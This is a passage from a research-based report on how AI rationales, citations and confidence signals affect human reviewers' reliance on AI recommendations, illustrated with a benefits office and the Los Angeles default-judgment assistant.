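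The AI was right more often than not, so following it more should have raised accuracy a little. But in an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. Even if both had risen equally, a study of this size could easily have missed the gain in accuracy. When an AI is right in 70% of cases, following it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, adds only two points of accuracy. Still, large benefits from the rationales look unlikely. The result also gives less reason to hope that explanations start to work once people get feedback, as Berger and colleagues did based on older experiments, though 20 cases provide little practice.

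Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which the task was to pick the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. In one half of the session the explanation was a written rationale, and in the other it was a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. The results for both kinds together were:

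| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. The experiment was small, but a second one with 100 students gave a similar result. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and nothing the researchers added to the answer made a significant difference.

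Medical training does not seem to prevent over-reliance on AI that explains itself in writing. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, with different types of explanation or none. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much.

### Which errors rationales increase

Most of these experiments gave people exercises, but MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, let researchers study the real first screening of entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators on 48 entries. The evaluators worked without AI, with only a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and a rationale, also written by GPT-4.

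Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Written rationales increased compliance further but did not improve evaluators' decisions. Lane and colleagues attribute the further increase to how persuasive the text was and how well its verdicts on the criteria fitted together. A coherent rationale apparently persuaded many evaluators, although a model can write one just as easily for a wrong recommendation.

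Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that, in a later version of the paper, the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an expert panel to identify mistakes. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected substantially more entries that the panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the same version, adds that they let through fewer entries that the panel would have rejected.

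The two versions differ on whether people given rationales did better than people without AI. In the 2025 version, both AI groups did better. In the later version, as Wright quotes it, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Neither version provides evidence that adding rationales helped.

The equivalent mistake in the benefits office is refusing someone who is entitled to money. A written case for refusal gives the reviewer a reason she can adopt without further work, so an office that introduces rationales should count overrides of refusals and payments separately. If reviewers start to overturn fewer refusals while the system's accuracy stays the same, more applicants are being denied money they are entitled to.

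The effect of a rationale also depends on the type of question. In the earlier analysis, Lane and colleagues found that rationales made no difference when the AI rejected an entry on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. A well-written rationale is therefore likely to sway reviewers more on whether two flatmates live as a couple, which is closer to the subjective criteria, than on whether a claimant's income exceeds a limit, which resembles the objective ones.

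The effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators, so an office should not assume that experience protects its staff. Expertise may matter more in other fields. *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (HospiMedica International, 2026) describes MIT research on skin disease in which the benefits and risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise.

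Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they were shown a rationale. Perhaps a rationale gives sceptical evaluators something specific to check. But evaluators who already disagree with a recommendation may click more because they are looking for reasons to override it, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

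All these results rely on a panel of experts to judge quality, and experts can misjudge a new venture. Many questions in a benefits office have a legal answer, so a similar experiment there could measure errors more directly.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI system does not

A reviewer who phones the man's old employer may learn that the payment was severance, a fact that is not in the file. She should then override the refusal, however persuasive the rationale based on the payslip is. Chen and colleagues tested whether people still use knowledge from outside the file after they have seen an AI's reasoning.

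Researchers asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict which candidates a company would hire. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and personality fit had the largest weight in the formula that set the right answers. In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI saw that score. In the next 20, the participants saw it, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. Participants decided once before they saw the AI's recommendation and again afterwards. Some saw no reasoning with the recommendation, some saw brief reasoning and some saw extensive reasoning.

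| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when neither saw the third score | Agreement when only the person saw it | Gain in accuracy from the third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone used the additional score and became more accurate. But the people who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than the others, even though they knew at that stage that the AI lacked the most important fact. They had already recorded their own answers, so the reasoning must have persuaded some of them to change their answers or keep wrong ones.

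The last column may overstate the harm. Chen and colleagues note that the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when the AI was the better judge. The groups that saw reasoning therefore started higher and had less room to improve, which could account for part of the 3.2-point difference between no reasoning and extensive reasoning. The task was also artificial, with a formula in place of a real employer, and the participants were not professional recruiters.

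The finding is still a concern for the benefits office, because knowledge from outside the file is one of the best reasons to have a reviewer. Chen and colleagues suggest studying systems that ask users what they know before making a recommendation. In the man's case, asking "Is any of this payment severance?" would be more useful than adding another paragraph about the income limit.

### Reasons that make checking cheaper

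In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues respond to the more discouraging results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If checking the explanation is as hard as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which participants could either read the passage or examine the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally demanding, so it is not surprising that participants accepted the AI's answer.

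The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who used a simulated AI to help them find the exit of a maze. In hard mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, because following a marked path takes much less effort than finding one. In easy mazes, they made little difference. Explanations were less useful when they were harder to follow, and people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when correct answers paid more.

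The same reasoning applies to the office's reviewers. Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes to read a rationale. If it mentions the severance payment, she needs five more minutes to check the claim. If it states only that income is too high, she has to go through the whole file, which takes 15 more minutes. Assume that a check always reveals an error if there is one. Since 23.5% of recommendations are wrong, the five-minute check is worthwhile if she values catching an error at more than 21 minutes of her time. The 15-minute check is worthwhile only if she values it at more than 64 minutes.

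The problem gets worse as the system becomes more accurate. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, even the five-minute check would be worthwhile to the reviewer only if catching an error were worth more than 500 minutes of her time. The family facing eviction would think it was worth that much, but the reviewer has to spend the time, and she may never learn that her check prevented the eviction.

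Cohen and colleagues' third experiment shows how well a rationale can work under good conditions. The researchers gave 80 students logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose ten questions, six of which the model had answered correctly.

| What the students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
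|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's answer and its rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

When students saw the AI's rationale, they followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is what a rationale is meant to achieve. They also scored above the AI's 60%. An LSAT question is a short text, and a written argument about it uses the same words, so a reader can compare the two quickly. A verbal account of a visual puzzle is much harder to check. This difference fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument, but Cohen and colleagues caution that the experiments also used different models and explanations of different quality, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Even the best group of students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

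*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives a more typical result. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, but people overrode wrong advice no more often than before. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Rationales are therefore more useful to the office when they contain something to check. A reviewer who reads "The payslip shows 3,900, including a severance payment of 2,400, and the limit is 2,000" can see within seconds that the system may have counted the wrong amount, whereas "Income is above the limit" gives her nothing new to examine. The detailed rationale would be useful even if it did not reflect how the model reached its answer, because she can check it against the payslip. Cited explanations take this idea further by linking each statement to its source passage.

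### What rationales cost in time

Reviewers need 1,200 minutes a week to read rationales, and whether the office recovers that time depends on what each reviewer does next. If a rationale leads her to the right line, she spends three minutes reading and five checking instead of 15 minutes on a review. The office would save 2,800 minutes a week if every rationale were this good. If she still had to work through the whole file, each case would take 18 minutes and the office would lose the full 1,200. She could also read the rationale and accept it without checking, which would take only three minutes, and a manager who saw only the average time per case might mistake this for a great success.

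Experiments are little help in predicting which of these will happen. Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw the extremely persuasive rationales took much longer to decide, though their times varied widely, and were no more accurate. But the researchers started the clock only when the full text had appeared, so their figures leave out some of the reading. The words appeared at about 16 a second on average, roughly four times normal reading speed, so anyone who read every word of a neutral rationale should have needed more time after the clock started. Only the extremely persuasive rationales clearly slowed people down, so some participants were probably skimming.

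Clinicians' time is more expensive, and *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and diagnostic accuracy. An office that times its own cases should also have a second person decide a sample of them again, because a short review time can mean either that the reviewer found the error quickly or that they stopped looking.

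Cutting each rationale from 750 words to 150 would save the office 960 minutes of reading a week, but it would probably not make reviewers more independent. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, brief reasoning increased agreement with the AI almost as much as extensive reasoning did.

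## Explanations that cite the case file

An explanation can cite the evidence in the case file, such as the payslip line that supports a finding about a person's income. The reviewer can then check the facts, which matters because an argument can be persuasive even when its facts are wrong.

Fok and Weld build a general theory on this difference in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the recommendation. They compare this to mathematical puzzles that take very long to solve but little time to check. For example, it can be extremely hard to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection.

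Fok and Weld list 29 published tests of explanations. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not produce a clear benefit of this kind. This pattern is weak evidence because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

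### From a legal requirement to a quoted line

The default judgments in Los Angeles are a good test of the theory, because most of the legal questions are about whether a document contains a particular fact. Besides the judgments that the court should have refused or reduced, the audit of 188 granted cases found that 32% had an error the creditor should have corrected before judgment. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students annotate every file independently, and took the majority view as the right answer. Each file took an annotator 14 minutes on average.

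The Default Assistant produces a structured explanation, with a separate finding for each legal requirement. Lawyers from the research team and the court agreed on seven requirements and split them into smaller questions. One requirement concerns the debtor's last payment. The complaint must state its date, a sworn declaration must support that date, and the creditor must have sued within four years of it. The case meets the requirement only if it passes on all three points. For each question, the program then goes through these steps:

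1. It converts the filings to text, page by page, and retrieves the four or ten pages closest in meaning to the question.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables needed to answer it.
3. Ordinary software searches the filings for each passage, replaces the model's copy with the text it finds there, and discards anything it cannot find.
4. The model receives the surviving passages and writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

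In one example, the reviewer sees the finding that the last payment was on 4 December 2022, the sentence from the complaint that gives this date, and a link to the page. She then answers the question herself. She can reject one finding without redoing the rest.

Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, so they may choose whatever sources fit the conclusion the model has already reached. Worledge and colleagues had the model select its evidence first because earlier experiments had produced fewer unsupported statements that way. The search in step 3 keeps out invented quotations, but it can't establish that a real quotation supports the finding. Many filings are scans, so a digit that the software misread in step 1 could probably pass too.

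The researchers also ran a name-swapping test, which an office needs if it wants to detect hidden bias. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest a particular race and gender. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

### What the law students gained

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, and both groups used the same checklist.

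Average accuracy per requirement was about 93.7% with the assistant and 88.4% without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 6.0% is the same gain relative to 88.4%. Each requirement took about 37 seconds instead of 49, which is 25.9% less time. If the benefits office's reviewers saved the same share of time on their 400 applications, they would need about 4,450 minutes a week instead of 6,000, and the office's total saving would rise from 38% to about 54%, before arbitration. This estimate includes the time spent reading the AI system's output.

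The table shows results without the assistant, then with it, for 204 case reviews in each group. The counts of defects and wrong rejections are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

| Requirement | Accuracy | Defects caught | Sound items wrongly rejected | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78%, 88% | 29, 31 (of 32) | 42, 23 | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86%, 95% | 11, 12 (of 14) | 26, 9 | 30% |
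| Debtor's address | 85%, 92% | 13, 12 (of 19) | 25, 9 | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88%, 93% | 3, 3 (of 6) | 22, 11 | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95%, 98% | no defects | 10, 4 | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97%, 99% | no defects | 7, 3 | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90%, 91% | 11, 17 (of 18) | 13, 18 | 24% |

Only the first three gains in accuracy are statistically significant. The requirements with those gains make a reviewer search several pages for a specific fact, so Fok and Weld's theory predicts the most benefit there. The assistant saved less time on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning once the reviewer has found the documents, and on proof of agreement, which is usually in one place.

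Students with the assistant made 76 fewer errors in total than students without it. They missed 14 defects compared with 22, and wrongly rejected 77 sound items compared with 145, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer unfounded objections. That would do little for the court, which rarely objects. It granted all of the roughly 90 requests that the researchers had sampled at random, including six with a defect that should have prevented judgment. The court needs to catch more of those defects, but there is little evidence that the assistant would help it do so. Students with the assistant rejected nine of 11 such cases, and students without it rejected eight.

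The last row of the table may be the best result for debtors, even though accuracy hardly changed. With the assistant, students caught 17 of 18 excessive requests instead of 11, but they also raised five more false objections, which almost cancelled out the gain in accuracy. A debtor would gladly accept five needless checks to avoid six inflated judgments. But according to the paper, this difference comes from only one or two cases, so several students may have been reading the same files.

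### How much the students relied on the assistant

The assistant alone was right on about 92.7% of requirements, so a student who accepted every recommendation without opening a page would have achieved 4.3 of the 5.3 points. The students who used it did about one point better than that, which could be chance.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on the amount requested they were two points less accurate than the assistant alone. No student recorded an answer before seeing the recommendation, so the study cannot show how often a student gave up a right answer because of it.

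Several features of the experiment make it hard to predict what would happen in court:

- The students were new to the work, whereas court staff may have reviewed hundreds of these cases.
- They had ten minutes per case, compared with about four at the court. The website marked unfinished items as satisfied when time ran out, so a shorter limit could have led to more unexamined approvals.
- The checklist may have made the unassisted students better than court staff, who don't have one in this form.
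- Only 89 of the 1,428 items in each group were defective, and two requirements had no defects at all.
- Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would have produced 792 reviews. The published comparison uses 408, and the paper does not explain the gap.

GPT-4.1 is also far behind current models. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that would not show whether reviewers would catch the rest. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should be a much better guide. Stanford Law School describes the aim as "to augment, not replace, human review".

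### Citations compared with uncited advice

Every recommendation in the Los Angeles experiment came with citations, so its results can't show what the citations added. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without sources, in an experiment with 308 people and difficult general-knowledge questions. Each answer came with a written explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

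| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Seeing sources alone made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation eliminated most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. The Default Assistant shows both sources and explanations, although its explanations are much shorter than those tested.

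When the AI's answer was wrong, people spent about half a minute longer on the question if they had links. But 189 of the 308 never clicked one, so for them a link could only be a sign of credibility. The web pages were mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so anyone who read them had a good chance of noticing the contradiction. But the Default Assistant writes its findings from the same passages it shows, so a wrong finding will usually appear to fit them. Citations to a case file may therefore give less protection than these results suggest.

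How easily reviewers can reach the evidence probably matters too. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away on the same screen. They rated the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used the documents less when there was also a written explanation.

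In a small pilot, some participants focused so closely on the documents that they ignored the AI's verdict, and the researchers changed the task to make people consider it. A benefits office would want its reviewers to focus on the documents this way, and could encourage it by showing the quoted lines before the finding and explanation.

Citations can also help with calculated figures. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis steps behind them. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. Those ratings measure belief, though, and may not carry over to decisions.

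### Highlighting and summaries

Another experiment with law students seems to support highlighting the source text over summarizing it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 students to answer questions about three legal complaints. Students who saw AI highlighting in the text took 941 seconds on average, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without AI. A one-sentence AI summary saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those who had only highlighting. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

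However, the shade of the highlighting showed how much each word had influenced the model when it wrote the summary, which is not a form of citation. Students with highlighting did no better than the others on questions whose answers were in highlighted text, and Nielsen and colleagues could not establish why highlighting made people faster. They also describe an earlier test, with only two legal editors, in which this kind of shading saved time but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary did not.

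The researchers also used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the AI summary good enough to publish, a standard that 58 of 100 met. The experiment is good evidence that marking up a document can save time without making people less accurate when the AI works well, but it doesn't show what happens when the AI marks the wrong lines.

### A true quotation that does not support the finding

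The AI system at the benefits office might quote the line "Total pay: 3,900" from the man's last payslip and conclude that his income is above the limit of 2,000. Software that checks whether the quotation appears in the file would accept it, but the finding is wrong because 2,400 of that total is severance pay. A reviewer who opens the payslip can see this on the next line. If she reads only the quotation, she will think she has checked the finding.

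Doctors made a similar mistake in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions about skin disease. They then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

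The physicians judged that only 60.6% of the cited passages supported the answer. Their ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The system was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found at least one supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. But physicians sometimes thought that a citation supported a wrong answer. When they had started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they found no support for the wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 if they thought that a citation supported it.

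These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a physician who already doubted her answer may have been quicker to see support for another. The study also had no group without citations, so it does not show that citations increased overall reliance on wrong answers. Still, as Chanda and colleagues point out, no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. They suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence that settles the question. Their physicians also had to rate every passage before continuing, so they probably paid more attention to the citations than a busy caseworker would.

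The office should therefore ask its reviewers to check whether the quotation is enough to prove the conclusion, not just whether it is relevant. For the payslip, she should ask whether this line proves that his income is too high, and whether anything else on the page could change the answer. If the quotation fails that test, she should review the whole file, since the skin-disease system was wrong about a third of the time when its citations gave no support.

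### Evidence that the system never retrieved

A citation can only point to something the system found. Suppose only the letter from the man's old employer, not the payslip, shows that the payment was severance. If the system retrieves the payslip and misses the letter, the reviewer gets an accurate quotation and a finding that seems to follow from it, with no hint that another page contradicts the finding.

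The Default Assistant looks at four or ten pages for each question, from files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues report that it rarely missed relevant pages in their development cases, but there were only 20 of these. After up to three rounds of searching, Chanda and colleagues' system classified its own evidence as sufficient for only 45.5% of the questions in the main test set. The physicians saw only questions from that group, so their results come from cases where the search appeared to have worked.

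Missing documents are a particular problem because an explanation may let a reviewer verify one answer but not its opposite. Fok and Weld note that an illegal path through a maze does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, one quotation can prove that a file contains a sworn declaration, but no quotation can prove that it doesn't, so the reviewer has to search the whole file.

In Los Angeles, a false "Not Satisfied" leads to extra work for the court or the creditor, but in the benefits office, the finding "no proof that the applicant lost his job" could lead to a refusal. Citations are therefore least useful for checking some of the findings that harm applicants most. The office could require staff to search the full file and ask the applicant for the document before anyone refuses a claim for lack of proof.

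### Questions that no passage settles

Fok and Weld compare two uses of the same kind of highlighting. When an AI system answers where Albert Einstein was born, a person can check the answer against one highlighted sentence from a trusted source. When the system is asked whether a film review is positive, it can highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects and answer yes, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to judge that answer.

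Whether two flatmates live as a couple is a question of the second kind. The system could correctly quote a joint electricity bill as evidence that they do, while separate bank accounts and a sublet agreement elsewhere in the file suggest that they don't. The reviewer has to weigh all of this evidence. A finding of "Satisfied" with one quotation below it would make a judgement look like a fact she only had to confirm.

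Another of their maze examples suggests a better design. If a maze has three exits and someone has to find the closest, a marked path to one does not help much, because another might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, though they have not tested this. For the flatmates, the office could have the system set out the passages for and against, without a recommendation. That would take longer to read, and the system could still leave out something important, but the reviewer would have to make the judgement herself.

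Even requirements that look factual depend on decisions about what counts as proof. Two trained annotators agreed only 88% of the time on whether a Los Angeles file met the requirement for the last payment. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of second-hand evidence. If they adopt it, a quotation that meets a requirement today may no longer be enough, and somebody will have to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

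## What uncertainty signals mean and how reviewers use them

Citations make a finding quicker to check, but the benefits office's reviewers still have 400 applications a week and can't examine all of them with the same care. The office can add an uncertainty signal to each file, such as a percentage or a coloured flag, to show reviewers which files are most likely to contain a mistake. A signal can be accurate on average, though, and still be useless for telling those files from the rest.

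### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI system is right in 85 of 100 cases and reports 85% confidence in all 100. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 85% of the cases marked 85% are right. But it doesn't help a reviewer find the 15 errors, because every case has the same score. She needs a signal with good discrimination, which means that right recommendations tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

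The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the cases into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of recommendations that were right. They then add up the gaps, weighting each by the band's share of all cases. With *n* cases in a band and *N* in total:

ECE = sum over all bands of (*n*/*N*) × |average confidence − accuracy|

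The AI system gets 306 of the office's 400 reviewed applications right. Its confidence on them might look like this.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 96% | 160 | 93% | 144 | 90% | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| 80% to 90% | 120 | 85% | 90 | 75% | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 80 | 70% | 50 | 62.5% | 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 |
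| 50% to 60% | 40 | 55% | 22 | 55% | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |
| Total | 400 | | 306 | 76.5% | ECE = 5.7 points |

A system that marked all 400 applications 76.5% would have an ECE of zero, so on this measure it would look better.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The system in the table scores about 0.69, counting ties within a band as half, while the one that gives every recommendation 76.5% confidence scores 0.5. If a reviewer has time to recheck only 200 files and starts with the lowest confidence, she will open about 68 of the 94 files with a wrong recommendation. If every file has the same confidence, she will open about 47 of them.

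*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) notes that the ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, and that it can underestimate the true calibration error. The ECE can also hide a small group of cases that go badly wrong. If the system misreads every payslip with severance pay and assigns 98% confidence to the resulting refusals, the ECE will hardly change because such payslips are rare.

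### Where the numbers come from

Software that chooses between fixed outcomes normally gives each one a probability. A language model also assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so Steyvers and colleagues could read off the probabilities it gave to the answers A, B, C and D. For questions without fixed answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". An office has to compare these probabilities with known outcomes, as in the table, before it can assume that answers rated 90% are right nine times in ten.

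Agreement across repeated runs, which Google DeepMind used in its fact-checking trial, measures only how consistent a model's answers are. A model that mistakes a severance payment for wages in all 50 runs will show full agreement even though its answer is wrong.

The easiest way to get an uncertainty signal is to ask the model to state its confidence. An office can do this even if the vendor doesn't reveal the model's internal probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which stated confidence was less accurate than those probabilities. There is also no guarantee that answers marked "I am 80% sure" will be right 80% of the time.

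Conformal prediction does offer a mathematical guarantee, although a narrower one than it may seem. It produces a set of possible outcomes that contains the right one at a rate the office chooses. For a rate of 90%, the office could proceed like this:

1. It takes 499 past applications with known outcomes and notes the probability that the AI system gave to the correct outcome in each.
2. It finds the level that this probability reached in 450 of the 499 cases. Suppose it is 15%.
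3. For each new application, it shows the reviewer every outcome with a probability of at least 15%.

The set for a clear case might contain only "pay in full", while the set for an unclear one might contain both "pay a reduced amount" and "refuse". If the new applications come from the same mix as the old ones, the sets will contain the right outcome at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets.

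The guarantee applies to all cases together, so it can fail for particular groups. If the sets contain the right outcome for 95% of 900 employees but only 45% of 100 self-employed people, the overall rate is still 90%. The guarantee may also fail for the sets that look most certain. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain a single outcome, which is right in 51 of them. The other 40 contain several outcomes, and 39 of those sets include the right one. The overall rate is again 90%, but the single outcomes are right only 85% of the time.

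If the office calibrates the 15% level on all its applications but shows reviewers the sets only for the 400 hard ones routed to them, the guarantee doesn't cover what they see. The office needs a separate sample of hard cases, and a new sample whenever the rules change.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) observes that research on measuring uncertainty has largely looked at AI systems in isolation. In a benefits office, a reviewer who has spoken to the applicant's old employer may know that the right outcome is one the software left out of its set of possible outcomes, and she should be free to choose it.

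### How well calibrated current models are

Language models' confidence tends to match their overall accuracy better than it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUCs for this separation cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its errors to 5%.

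The office's 400 applications have almost the same error rate, 23.5%. With a signal like that, reviewers would have to recheck more than half of the correct recommendations, as well as wrong ones, before the error rate among the recommendations they didn't recheck fell to 5%.

The results behind that range date from 2024 and 2025, so they cover weaker models than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't show that they are less confident about the answers they still get wrong. The newest models preferred their own output in Epoch AI's tests, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

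*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) argues that calibration failures extend far beyond what the ECE and similar measures capture. This is especially true of agents, which repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence, check a result or ask for help. For example, a benefits system might stop searching a file before it reaches the employer's letter, and an ECE calculated from its final recommendations wouldn't show where it went wrong.

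To measure calibration on its own cases, the office would need independent answers for a fairly large sample. With 40 cases in a band and an accuracy of 55%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

### Noisy cases and missing knowledge

Two applications with the same 60% confidence may need different treatment, depending on why the confidence is low. In one, past decisions conflict on whether two flatmates count as a couple, so giving the AI system more examples would not help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. The other includes a handwritten bus receipt in a language the system has seen too few examples of. More examples would help here, and this is called epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge.

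The distinction could help a reviewer, who can probably judge the receipt better than the system if she reads its language. But the boundary is hard to draw. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, point out that adding a relevant variable can reduce noise, so a phone call to the flatmates might turn a toss-up into a clear case. ICLR's *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* goes further and argues that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty directly contradict each other.

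Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. Eighty people estimated the prices of 12 houses, then saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their estimates. The researchers told half of them that the range reflected noise in the data and the other half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. People relied less on the advice as the range got wider, but the stated source of the uncertainty made no significant difference.

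In a second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices. One group saw only the AI's price range, and the other also saw a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average person who saw only the range moved 48% of the way from their first estimate to the middle of the range, compared with 45% for those who also saw the ratings. People who saw the ratings moved 88% of the way when both were very low and 18% when both were very high. Again, people responded to the amount of uncertainty, but the kind had no measurable effect.

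This may be because participants could not act on the distinction. They had four facts about each house and no way to find out more, while a reviewer can phone somebody or ask a colleague to read a receipt. The experiments also showed that people moved much less towards the AI's estimate when its range included their own first guess, apparently because they took the range as confirmation. A wide range includes more wrong guesses, so a reviewer could feel reassured by a range whose width should worry her. The same could happen with a large conformal set.

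A newer experiment, *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), did find a difference. Its 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced their reliance on the AI, but noise reduced it more than lack of knowledge did. A benefits office needs the opposite, because its reviewers can contribute more when the system lacks knowledge. The office could print the reason and the next step, such as "Could not read this receipt. Ask someone who knows the language", instead of a label like "epistemic uncertainty: high".

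### What readers infer from the text

If a rationale comes without a numerical confidence estimate, the reader has to judge its reliability from the prose. To measure how much information readers lose without the estimate, Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

The models' internal probabilities were a fairly good signal, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the text conveyed little of that signal to readers. Readers' estimates had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

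In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates were higher when the phrase expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, the readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

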